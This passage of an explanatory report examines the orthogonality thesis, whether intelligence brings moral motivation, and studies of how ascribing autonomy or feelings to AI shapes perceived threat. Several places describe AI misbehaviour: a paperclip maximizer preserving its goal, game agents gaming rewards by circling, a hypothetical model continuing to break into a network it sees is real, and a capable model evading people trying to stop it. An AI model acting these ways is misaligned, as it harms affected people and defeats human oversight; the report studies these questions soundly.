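**Moral truths.** The argument's first step, that there are objective moral truths, is a respectable view. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards it, and 26% leaned the other way. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites these figures but rejects the argument as a whole. Even if there are moral truths, they might not favor human beings. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) considers the possibility that what matters is the total amount of pleasure in the universe. A perfectly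 moral machine might then turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. The blog post accepts this sort of outcome, on the grounds that if killing us really were good, we ought not to resist. This position is consistent, but it gives people no reason to think AI is safe.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence rely on two different ideas of intelligence. A machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. A being with general intelligence can step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because the child's enjoyment matters more. Müller and Cannon imagine a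 superintelligent machine built to play Go. If it can work out that being switched off would stop it from winning, they ask, why couldn't it also work out that some things matter more than winning?

Häggström replies that the machine could *consider* this idea. But if it cares only about winning, "matters more" can only mean "leads to more wins", which makes the idea false. He adds that the machine could understand that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and not care. Dung concedes even more. He says a superintelligent machine might give the best answers to moral questions and write the best papers on ethics without wanting to act on any of it. In this report's terms, both sides can agree that such a machine would have great moral competence, but they disagree about its moral motivation.

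Häggström explains why a machine might keep a bad goal after thinking it over. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Protecting ecosystems would produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. It would change only in unusual circumstances. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless the machine switched goals, and promise to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it did.

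But Müller and Cannon point out that people do change their goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we don't revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers put a cause ahead of food. His other answer, that people and machines may differ in this respect, is better. Häggström adds that people often don't know what their final goals are, so when they seem to change a goal, they may still be working out what it is.

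Many philosophers believe that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must feel some motivation to do it. In the 2020 survey, 41% of the specialists leaned towards this view and 45% against it. Dung argues that even if the view is true, it would not make AI less dangerous, because it is about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the view implies that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine is no less intelligent or dangerous. Similarly, Ruth's refusal to call an unfeeling machine intelligent did not make it less capable.

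The dispute isn't settled. Häggström acknowledges that his explanation assumes a machine can have a fixed final goal that no amount of reasoning would change, which his opponents deny. But their argument needs every step to hold. Suppose someone gives each of its three steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and also gives a 70% chance that the true morality favors human survival. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Even the blog post's author thinks the orthogonality thesis is about as likely to be true as false, and puts the chance that AI will end humanity at around 8%.

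### Intelligence and conduct in people

Philosophers on both sides of the debate over whether intelligence leads to morality cite scientists as evidence. Armstrong lists brilliant scientists whose ethics were "all over the map", including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and the mathematician and murderer Ted Kaczynski. By contrast, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that few great scientists supported the Nazis. Dung takes this seriously as a reason to link intelligence with moral insight, noting that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

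Neither list proves much. Armstrong chose his examples to show variety, and clever people could still generally behave better even if a few are villains. Many of the scientists who left in Aaronson's example were Jewish or had Jewish spouses, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so their departure is weak evidence that intelligence had given them better values.

Criminologists have found that convicted offenders score somewhat lower on intelligence tests, on average, than other people. This fits the lay belief better, but the correlation is weak and has several possible causes. Poverty and bad schooling can both lower test scores and push people towards crime, and clever offenders may be harder to catch. Clever people also have more to lose by going to prison, which gives them a reason to obey the law that doesn't depend on conscience and that a machine might not share.

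Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by a lack of empathy and remorse, looks like a more direct test of whether someone can know moral norms without caring about them. Dung thinks psychopaths may be real examples of people who can. But he also reports that the philosopher Peter Railton cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits as evidence for the opposite view. Railton suggests that people learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of the world together, so a failure in one kind of learning damages the other. If so, a broadly intelligent machine might by default respond to moral considerations too.

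The two arguments need different evidence. A single psychopath who understood right and wrong perfectly would show that a person can know what is right without caring about it. To support Railton, psychopaths would need to understand less *on average*, and a few brilliant exceptions wouldn't matter. The blog post offers another answer to these exceptions, arguing that people often fail to do what they know they have most reason to do, but a fully rational AI would not. This assumes that a superintelligent AI would be rational in this demanding sense, as well as good at getting what it wants, which Bostrom's side disputes.

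Damasio's patients may be more informative than either list of scientists. Some researchers have described their condition as "acquired sociopathy" because their behavior resembled mild sociopathy. Elliot's social knowledge was intact, but he no longer used it to manage his life. This suggests that a person can know how to behave without being moved to behave that way. But the patients were more reckless than cruel, and their main failing was in looking after their own interests, so their cases are weak evidence about morality in particular.

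### Intelligence and conduct in AI systems

Simple AI systems offer the clearest evidence that ability and goals can vary separately. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward and learns to get as much of it as possible. Dung notes that such systems can become excellent at maximizing almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. Some AI systems trained to play video games have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points without playing the game as intended. It is less clear whether training on almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligent machine. If only some rewards could, this would limit the goals such a machine might have.

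Language models seem to support the idea that intelligence leads to morality, because they have become better at discussing morality as they have become more capable. People have preferred GPT-4's explanations of right and wrong to those of university students. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats this moral understanding as a reason to doubt stories in which a superintelligent machine causes a disaster by following a badly worded order. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve the behavior of robots, reports that its results appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because general intelligence naturally brings common sense and so makes the paperclip scenario unlikely.

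These results are reassuring about one kind of accident, because a machine with common sense is less likely to misunderstand what people want. But they concern moral competence and leave open whether a machine would be motivated to act morally. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with intelligent machines having common sense. Bostrom's paperclip maker could know exactly what people want and still prefer to make paperclips.

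Training could also be a simpler explanation for why more capable models give better moral answers. Companies train commercial language models on human feedback, rewarding answers that people approve of, and the companies with the most capable models also have strong reasons to prevent bad answers. Capability and moral answers would then improve together even if neither caused the other. Capability probably helps, since a model has to understand a norm before it can learn to follow it. But a developer who rewarded callous answers could presumably produce an equally capable model that gave them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing models of similar capability that have had different safety training.

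How a model acts when it has a task to finish is a harder test than what it says about morality. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a network they describe as a simulation, but have connected it to the internet by mistake. A model that cared about avoiding harm would stop once it saw signs that the network was real, while one that cared only about finishing the task might dismiss the signs and carry on. Both could be equally skilled at breaking in and give an excellent answer if asked whether it is wrong to break into a stranger's network.

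Even when a model has done no serious harm, the reason can be hard to determine. Its training may have given it good goals, or it may not have been capable enough to do serious harm. In the second case, greater intelligence would make the model more dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence led to morality.

### When the beliefs work as rules of thumb

The belief that intelligence requires feeling is defensible when applied to people. Someone with badly blunted emotions may make poor decisions about work, money and friends, even if they do well on tests. People may also want those who do certain jobs, such as therapists, to have feelings. But the belief is a poor guide to what machines can do, because it fails for any machine that has another way to tell promising options from bad ones, as game-playing programs already do. A system that feels nothing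 may still be able to plan, persuade or deceive.

A reader's comment under *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* sensibly suggests that intelligence leads to moral behavior only in agents that already care about others. A child who doesn't realize that stealing hurts people may stop after learning that it does, because the child already cares about not hurting people, but a psychopath who learned the same fact would carry on. Intelligence makes an agent better at acting on the concerns it has. Most people have some concern for others, so it is reasonable to expect a thoughtful person to avoid some of the harm that a thoughtless one would do by mistake.

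It is similarly reasonable to expect a more capable commercial AI model to understand instructions and moral norms better, as long as its developers have worked as hard on its conduct as on its abilities. This expectation could fail if the developers unknowingly rewarded the wrong behavior, if the model faced a situation unlike those it was trained on, if someone retrained it for another purpose, or if a norm got in the way of finishing a task. In any of these cases, a more intelligent model would be better at pursuing the wrong goal, and probably at getting around the people trying to stop it.

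## How ascribing feelings or independence to AI changes the threat people see

How dangerous an AI seems to people depends both on how intelligent they think it is and on whether they think it can act independently or feel. In experiments, describing an AI as acting on its own made people see AI as slightly more harmful. Describing an AI as having feelings had less consistent effects, sometimes making it more unsettling and sometimes more welcome.

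### An assistant called Corion

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) set out to separate autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI often combine the two, so a person who fears the sentient robot in a film may fear its independence rather than its capacity to feel.

The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 US adults. When 124 of them explained the words "autonomy" and "sentience", they associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decisions and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. They linked sentience mainly to emotions, pain and pleasure, but also to free will and human-like intelligence. These people treated intelligence as part of being sentient, which is roughly the converse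 of the requirement belief. The link to free will also suggests that the everyday idea of sentience already includes some autonomy. The last pilot tested the descriptions for the main experiments.

In those four experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional office assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. Each description consisted of seven statements and an anecdote about a cool breeze. In the autonomous version, Corion switched itself on when the room got cooler, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone turned it on. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards, while the non-sentient version felt nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime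 while its colleagues went home.

Corion does nothing wrong in any version, so if the autonomous one seems more threatening, its independence must be the reason. The overtime story makes the sentience comparison harder to interpret, because only a machine with feelings would have cause to resent the treatment.

Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. On seven-point scales, they also rated whether robots and AIs in general deserve respect and fairness, whether they may harm people, and whether governments should ban certain advanced developments. The harm questions didn't mention Corion. The experiments therefore measured how much a page of text about one invented machine changed people's views of AI in general.

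### Independence raised perceived harm more consistently than feeling

The first two experiments varied one capacity at a time. Perceived harm rose by about half a point when Corion was autonomous (*d* = 0.28) and by about the same amount when it was sentient (*d* = 0.32). These results suggest that people find feeling in an AI at least as threatening as independence.

But participants hadn't treated sentience and autonomy as separate. They rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous than the non-sentient one, although the text described only its senses and moods. Some of the threat they saw in a sentient Corion may therefore have come from the autonomy they assumed it had. In Experiments 3 and 4, Pauketat and colleagues described Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, so that they could compare sentient and non-sentient versions with the same stated autonomy.

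The table shows the effects as *d*. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics, and "none" means no reliable effect.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Sentience: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied | none | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 | not varied | 0.30 |
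| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | none | none | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | none | none | none |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in every experiment that varied it, while the effect of sentience disappeared once the descriptions also specified Corion's autonomy. But the effect of autonomy is small. With a *d* of 0.11, a random reader of an autonomous description has about a 53% chance of seeing more harm than a random reader of a non-autonomous one. In Experiment 4, the effect was barely statistically significant, and no two of the four groups differed reliably.

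The missing effect of sentience has several possible explanations. The simplest is that people fear a feeling machine mostly because they assume it will act on its own, and the later descriptions largely removed that assumption. Experiment 3 also took place after the release of ChatGPT, and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the change in the news could have affected people's reactions. Experiment 2 was fairly small, so its result may have been partly due to chance. Repeating Experiment 2 now, with sentience alone, would help to separate these explanations.

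The researchers also pooled all four experiments and found that sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy (*d* of 0.90 against 0.70). That average covers seven outcomes, only one of which is perceived harm, so it doesn't show that sentience is the more threatening of the two. Sentience had its largest effects on how much mind people saw in Corion. It also increased moral consideration more than autonomy did. In the two crossed experiments, it raised agreement that AIs deserve decent treatment by about 0.41 and 0.28, compared with 0.22 and 0.24 for autonomy. This resembles the older finding by Gray and colleagues that people are more reluctant to harm a character the more they think it can feel.

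### Why support for bans hardly moved

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful but did not increase support for bans. Sentience increased support for bans in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4, so it probably has no stable effect.

Perceived danger may still influence policy views. People who saw more harm in AI were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If support for bans moves about half as much as perceived harm, the effects of autonomy on perceived harm, between 0.11 and 0.28, would change support for bans by only 0.05 to 0.14, which experiments of this size could easily miss.

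The questions also matched the story poorly. One asked about a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and a story about an office assistant that reads about the wind seems unlikely to change anyone's mind about that.

### Why a feeling machine may be unsettling

Other research suggests that feelings do make machines more frightening. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kitchens and Meier in which an AI with both thought and emotion scared people more than an AI with only one of them. The Corion experiments don't fit that result well. Every version of Corion could solve problems, so the sentient ones had both capacities, but in the larger experiments people saw them as no more harmful than the others.

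Fear and perceived harm may depend on different things. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) treats seeing a threat as necessary for fear but not sufficient, because fear also depends on whether people think they can cope. A tourist who knows that a station is full of pickpockets may not be afraid if her money is in an inside pocket. If people feel less able to handle a machine that has emotions as well as intelligence, they could fear it more without rating AI as more harmful.

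Older research concerns the eeriness of robots. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori described the "uncanny valley", the observation that robots that look almost human can be creepier than those that look less human. Some explanations focus on the robot's appearance, which may remind people of death or disease. In a 2012 paper on "feeling robots and human zombies", the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner looked instead at the minds people see in machines. The idea in this and related work, as De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues summarize it in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025), is that a humanlike robot unsettles people because it reminds them of human feelings they don't believe it has.

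Later researchers call this kind of discomfort the "uncanny valley of mind". Pauketat and colleagues describe a study by Stein and colleagues in which people found a complex AI eerie with or without a humanlike body, and a simple algorithm eerie only when it had one. But people can find something eerie, such as a wax figure, without thinking it is dangerous.

Feelings may also make a machine seem harder to control. Pauketat and colleagues mention an experiment in which people playing a cooperation game trusted robots less when the robots expressed emotions than when they expressed moral values. In another study they cite, people trusted an emotion-aware chatbot more when they felt in control of it. Both results fit the idea that people mind a machine's emotions less when those emotions don't determine what it does.

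A third possibility is that AI feeling threatens people's sense of being special, though this probably depends on the kind of feeling. People already share pain and sensation with chickens and chimpanzees, and research on what people consider essentially human suggests that they feel more threatened when a nonhuman has capacities they regard as uniquely human, such as self-direction. The sentient Corion mostly enjoyed a cool breeze, which animals can also do. A machine that wrote about grief from experience might have bothered people more.

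### When feeling makes a machine more welcome

De Freitas and colleagues found that people can also object to robots for having too *little* mind. They define "anti-robot speciesism" as a tendency to deny robots humanlike capacities because robots don't belong to the human species. In the first of their six experiments, 204 people saw a photo of a present-day robot or a human, and the researchers told some of those shown a human that it was an advanced robot. Expected comfort with the figure in the photo averaged 7.01 out of 10 for the humans, 5.67 for the same humans labeled as robots, and 4.30 for the present-day robots.

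In the second experiment, 301 people imagined shopping at a pharmacy. They rated a woman who worked there 8.60 out of 10 for having consciousness and a soul, but only 1.68 when they believed she was a robot. They also felt much less comfortable with the robot, and the difference in perceived mind statistically accounted for the difference in comfort.

If a robot's lack of mind puts people off, persuading them that robots could have minds should reduce their aversion. In Study 4, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Participants then wrote why the arguments were probably true and rated a humanoid robot called Erica from 0 to 10.

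| Rating | Heard that robots can't be conscious | Heard that robots can be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a shop with robot staff | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 3.71 | 5.19 |
| Interest in the robot as a companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |
| Threat to jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |
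| Threat to human distinctiveness | 4.08 | 5.06 |

People who had heard the case for conscious robots were more comfortable with Erica, but also more inclined to say that such robots blur the line between humans and machines. The small differences for safety and jobs could easily be due to chance. Participants also chose where the researchers would donate a dollar. Half of those who had heard the case for conscious robots chose an organization that promotes humanlike robots over one that the researchers described as working to prevent them, compared with 40% of the other participants. This difference could also be due to chance.

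De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people's preference for conscious robots outweighs the threat to human distinctiveness, but the ratings don't support so strong a claim. A diner may enjoy a robot waiter's company and still be troubled by what such robots imply about human beings, and a question about comfort in restaurants doesn't measure which reaction matters more to him. Participants had also just written arguments for the view they had heard, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

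People presumably welcome feeling most in a machine meant to keep them company. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, had 46 people chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie's warm personality was based on "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that Jackie was a program that simulates social behavior without any mind. Those who read the first description rated Jackie's potential for a sense of connection higher, though still below the middle of the scale on average. They didn't think Jackie was any more likely to inspire or improve them.

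The study was small, and the descriptions didn't work very well. Only 12 of the 23 people who had read about Jackie's deep mind and emotion later agreed that Jackie was a warm, empathetic entity. The description also presented Jackie as warm, so people may have responded to the warmth rather than to the mind.

The job an AI does may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In a survey of 20 countries, Dong and Conway found that fear of AI in an occupation depended on the gap between the traits people think the work requires and those they think AI could have. Ascribing feelings to AI would narrow that gap for a companion or a waiter, but would make little difference for Corion, which does calculations.

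### Machines that need no instructions

The evidence on autonomy is more consistent. According to Pauketat and colleagues, a 2017 study by Złotowski and colleagues found that people who read about an autonomous robot saw more threat to human safety, resources, identity and uniqueness. They also became more negative about robots in general and more willing to halt robotics research. In the Corion experiments, by contrast, autonomy never affected support for bans. This may be partly because participants in those experiments read about an office assistant but were asked about banning AI-enhanced humans, while halting robotics research is more closely related to a worrying robot.

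Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, studied a more extreme reaction, belief in conspiracy theories about AI. Some of these theories say that governments and corporations use AI to control people, and others that AI itself is trying to take control. In a survey of 300 Americans, people who believed one kind tended to believe the other. Belief was stronger among people who thought AI could operate without human help (a correlation of 0.32), but was not reliably related to how intelligent they thought AI was (0.09). The pattern was similar for perceived threat to society, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.05. This suggests that people worry more about AI's independence than about its intelligence, although a survey can't show which belief came first, and suspicious people may be quicker to believe that AI is beyond human control.

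Three experiments tested the direction of the effect. Participants read about an AI in a shopping or banking app. The AI either needed input from users or worked without it, and it served either the users' interests or the company's. The table shows the average perceived threat to society on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | AI needs user input | AI works without it | AI serves users | AI serves the company |
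|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, United States | 2.66 | 3.31 | 2.82 | 3.16 |
| Banking app, United States | 2.98 | 3.19 | 2.80 | 3.35 |
| Shopping app, United States and China | 2.76 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 3.48 |

Participants found the more autonomous app more threatening in all three experiments, though only slightly so in the banking experiment, where they had barely noticed the difference in autonomy. In two of the three, perceived threat depended more on whose interests the app served than on its autonomy. People apparently care about what a machine is for as well as whether anyone is directing it. Autonomy also strengthened conspiracy beliefs in all three experiments, by between 0.5 and 0.9 points. In the first two, it did so about as much when the app served the user's interests as when it didn't.

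Privacy concerns could explain some of this. An app that recommends products without instructions has to learn what people want, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their description of autonomy raised the possibility of privacy invasions. A reader who concluded that the app was spying on its users wasn't necessarily reacting to its independence.

Autonomy also affects how people judge more familiar uses of AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* reports that people saw little threat in an AI that recognizes or predicts an illness or recommends a therapy, but were more apprehensive about one that decides on the treatment by itself. These uses require much the same medical knowledge, but when the AI decides by itself, no doctor can overrule a mistake.

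Part of this apprehension may rest on a misunderstanding. The review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* describes an argument by Johnson and Verdicchio that people become anxious about AI when they forget the humans who build and run it, and confuse a program's autonomy with a person's. This argument is fair for an app that a company can easily switch off, but it is a weaker answer to worries about systems that their developers can't fully control.

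### Threats to safety, to jobs and to human uniqueness

Psychologists often distinguish realistic threats, which are to things such as lives, jobs and resources, from symbolic threats, which are to values and identity. A driverless truck is a realistic threat to a truck driver, while a machine that writes moving poems may be a symbolic threat even to someone who doesn't make money from poetry. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about harm and bans don't distinguish between the two kinds of threat.

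The ratings of Erica show that averaging several kinds of threat can obscure a change in one of them. The case for conscious robots raised the perceived threat to human distinctiveness by about one point out of ten. If the researchers had averaged this with the threats to safety and jobs, the combined score would have risen only from 4.92 to 5.12, and they might have concluded that belief in conscious robots makes nobody feel threatened. Something similar could have happened with Corion. If its feelings made humans seem less special without making AI seem more dangerous, people's answers to questions about harm would probably not have shown the effect.

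Judging by the 2017 robot study, independence seems to raise all three threats, while consciousness raised only the threat to distinctiveness in the Erica experiment. This may be because a machine can take an accountant's job whether or not it has feelings. A machine that feels might be more of a threat in jobs that people think require feelings, such as a therapist's. But these are single experiments with different robots, and nobody seems to have varied both capacities while measuring each threat separately.

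The threat to distinctiveness may also affect how people see each other. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) reports experiments in which people saw machines that showed emotional intelligence as more humanlike, and could then come to see other people as less humanlike.

Surveys that ask about each threat separately find that people don't fear them equally. The University of Zurich reports that participants in one of its studies feared for their jobs more than for human survival. Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults and treated anxiety about losing work to machines as a separate dimension from fear of a machine revolt. In research on AI anxiety at work, *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* also distinguishes the fear of losing one's job from the belief that AI may operate without human oversight. A survey respondent who calls AI "threatening"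 could mean any of these.

### From invented machines to real ones

Participants in the Corion experiments mostly accepted what they read. The description of autonomy raised Corion's average autonomy rating from 12 to 75 out of 100, but this produced only a small change in perceived harm. Real products rarely come with seven statements about their inner life, and the people who chatted with Jackie were much harder to convince. An advertisement that calls a chatbot caring or independent will therefore probably affect perceived danger less than the experiments suggest.

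The actions of real machines could have more effect than those of Corion, which used its freedom harmlessly, to read about the weather. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* used a real example, social media platforms where only AI agents talk to each other. Reading about these platforms made its 170 US participants see AI as more of a threat to human existence, especially if they used AI heavily. So the effect of independence isn't limited to fiction, and familiarity with AI doesn't seem to protect against it. However, participants may have been reacting to something more specific than autonomy, the possibility that machines talking among themselves are planning something.

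The findings about feeling are harder to apply to real machines than those about independence. People can watch a car drive itself, but few believe that today's AI feels pleasure or pain, so experiments on sentience mostly measure reactions to something people consider imaginary. Pauketat and colleagues also point out that an AI that feels but can't act on its own is hard to picture.

What people say about a real machine's feelings may also depend on what they want from it. In De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment, telling participants that robots worked in hazardous conditions made them less willing to believe that a robot could understand it was being harmed, and less concerned about its treatment. If people deny feelings to machines that are useful to them, a survey may find that those who see no feeling in AI also worry least about it, even though that belief didn't cause their lack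 of worry.

59% of the US public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous, but feelings made no reliable difference in the crossed experiments. This may be because people find it hard to picture a machine that has feelings but only follows orders. The survey question didn't say whether the machine could act on its own. Many respondents probably imagined that it could, as the readers of Experiment 2 did, so some of the danger they saw may have come from the machine making its own decisions.

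## Why a lack of feeling reassures some people and alarms others

Few Americans think that today's AI has feelings, but many who think it has none still consider it intelligent. They may be reassured that such a machine can't hold a grudge, or alarmed that it can't feel pity. Researchers have found people who reason each way, but little evidence suggests that either kind of reasoning explains much of the public's worry about AI.

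### No emotions, no motive

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), by the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports that 59% of the US public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, based on a survey of 2,407 adults.

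Rethink Priorities' follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, recruited another 1,101 US adults online and asked them to explain their answers in their own words. Of these, 342 disagreed with the statement. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes, and a second reviewed the results and coded the answers again. They coded only what people had explicitly written, and one answer could count under several themes.

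The most common reason, given in 36% of the answers, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Another 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it wasn't a threat yet. Only 5.0%, about 17 people or 1.5% of everyone surveyed, said that AI wasn't capable of causing harm, typically because it wouldn't be sentient or have emotions.

Even these few people reasoned differently. One wrote that AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because "they don't experience actual emotion". This person could accept that AI is very intelligent and still see no danger. Another thought that computers were nowhere near intelligent or sentient enough, so they doubted AI's ability rather than its motive. A third, whose answer the researchers counted under human control of AI, wrote as reassurance that AI "has no conscience", though they may have been thinking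 of consciousness.

The 5.0% probably understates how many people hold such beliefs. People answering an open question tend to write whatever comes to mind first, so someone who thinks unfeeling machines are harmless may have written about climate change instead. But Rethink Priorities warns that stated reasons may be rationalizations. A person who finds talk of extinction silly might cite AI's lack of emotion to justify that reaction, and would still disagree with the statement even if someone refuted that reason. The respondents were also young, with a median age of 30, and the researchers didn't weight their answers to represent the country.

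Nobody seems to have repeated this coding in 2025 or 2026. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 US adults how worried they were about AI, but it did not code their reasons. Repeating the coding would be useful because many of the 2023 answers depended on how limited AI was then. One person, for example, mentioned that Siri couldn't reliably take dictation. Better AI should have weakened that kind of reassurance, but it gives no reason to abandon the argument that a machine without emotions has no motive.

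### No compassion, no right to decide

The best-known evidence that a lack of feeling counts against machines comes from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018). In its experiments, people in the United States and Canada read about a human or a computer making a decision that could ruin or end someone's life, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or computer to decide.

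| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike on a suspected terrorist | 3.53 | 1.90 |

The differences are medium to very large by the usual convention. Participants objected to the machine even when the surgery succeeded, so they weren't objecting only because they expected it to make worse decisions. The missile ratings likewise combine a version in which the strike killed the terrorist with one in which it killed four children instead.

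To find out why people objected, Bigman and Gray asked them how much agency and experience each decision-maker had. In the parole study, the computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. When the researchers accounted for these ratings, the gap in acceptability usually shrank a lot, and both capacities contributed in most of the experiments. In the experiment about a successful surgery, only agency clearly contributed.

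The experiments show that replacing a human with a machine makes a decision less acceptable to people. The evidence that they object because they see the machine as unfeeling is weaker, since it depends on correlations between ratings. Participants also hardly differed in how much feeling they saw in the machine. In the missile study, nearly everyone gave it the lowest possible score, while ratings of the human colonel varied widely. The analysis therefore relied mostly on differences in how much feeling people saw in the colonel, and we can learn little about machines from those.

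Two further experiments varied feeling directly. In one, 485 people read about a human colonel with a high or low capacity to feel. They rated his decision as less acceptable when he had a low capacity to feel (2.76 against 3.24), so a lack of feeling does count against a decision-maker. But the computer in the earlier missile study scored much lower still, at 1.90, so people seem to have other objections to machines as well.

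In the other experiment, 240 people listened to a medical computer that either spoke expressively and claimed to have emotions or spoke flatly and denied having them. Acceptability was 2.43 for the expressive version and 2.29 for the flat one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that the computer's emotions made it more acceptable but also eerie. A simpler explanation is that participants didn't believe the computer's claim to have emotions. They rated its capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5.

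People were more willing to involve a machine when it only gave advice. Of 100 participants asked who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 a doctor alone and 4 the computer alone. Many people will also accept an unfeeling machine if a direct comparison shows that it is clearly more likely to save the child. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95%. When separate groups each rated only one decision-maker, however, a higher success rate made no reliable difference.

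Bigman and Gray didn't test whether people object just as much to machines making decisions with no moral side. *Hiding Behind Machines* describes a later study in which people preferred human to artificial decision-makers especially strongly for financial decisions with moral implications, which suggests that morality makes some difference. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes research by Laakasuo which suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in order to respect a patient's autonomy. If that result is reliable, people's objections also depend on what the machine decides.

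People can object to a machine's decision without fearing the machine. A parent may not want a computer to choose a child's surgery, yet not believe that computers threaten humanity. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* comes closer to measuring alarm, reporting that participants felt more fear and anger, and less sympathy, towards an AI than towards a human driver. But this study also compared a machine with a person, not an unfeeling machine with a feeling one.

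### Do people name missing empathy as a worry?

A machine's lack of feeling alarms some people. In *‘That’s just weird’*, a 2025 interview study of experts' views on driverless cars, several experts doubted that a car should make decisions that could kill someone, because it lacked what one called "gut feeling, emotion or empathy". Another objected that a car would decide by logic alone, and said that it would need to know everything in the universe to do that perfectly. Interviews like these show that the worry exists, but not how common it is, and experts may not think like the general public.

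*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) classified 16.3% of US workers' fears about automation in their own work as concerns about a lack of human qualities or capabilities. This is only a rough measure of concern about AI's lack of feeling, because the category is broad. It might include both a nurse who thinks AI can't comfort patients and an accountant who simply thinks it lacks a skill.

Other people fear a machine with too much of a mind. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, an interview study, found fears that machines would dominate or attack people, and traced them to an unspoken assumption that machines can intend harm or outperform humans. Someone who fears a robot's intentions may not care whether it has empathy.

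People who are reassured by AI's lack of feeling and people who are alarmed by it may not disagree, because researchers asked them different questions. People who rejected the extinction statement were considering whether AI would *start* something terrible. Participants in the parole and surgery experiments were considering whether a machine should have power over someone when humans had deliberately given it that power. A person could sensibly believe that a computer will never want to conquer the world and also that it shouldn't decide who leaves prison. Nobody seems to have asked the same people both questions.

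### How worried Americans are

Most Americans are more negative than positive about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found the same overall result in each. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

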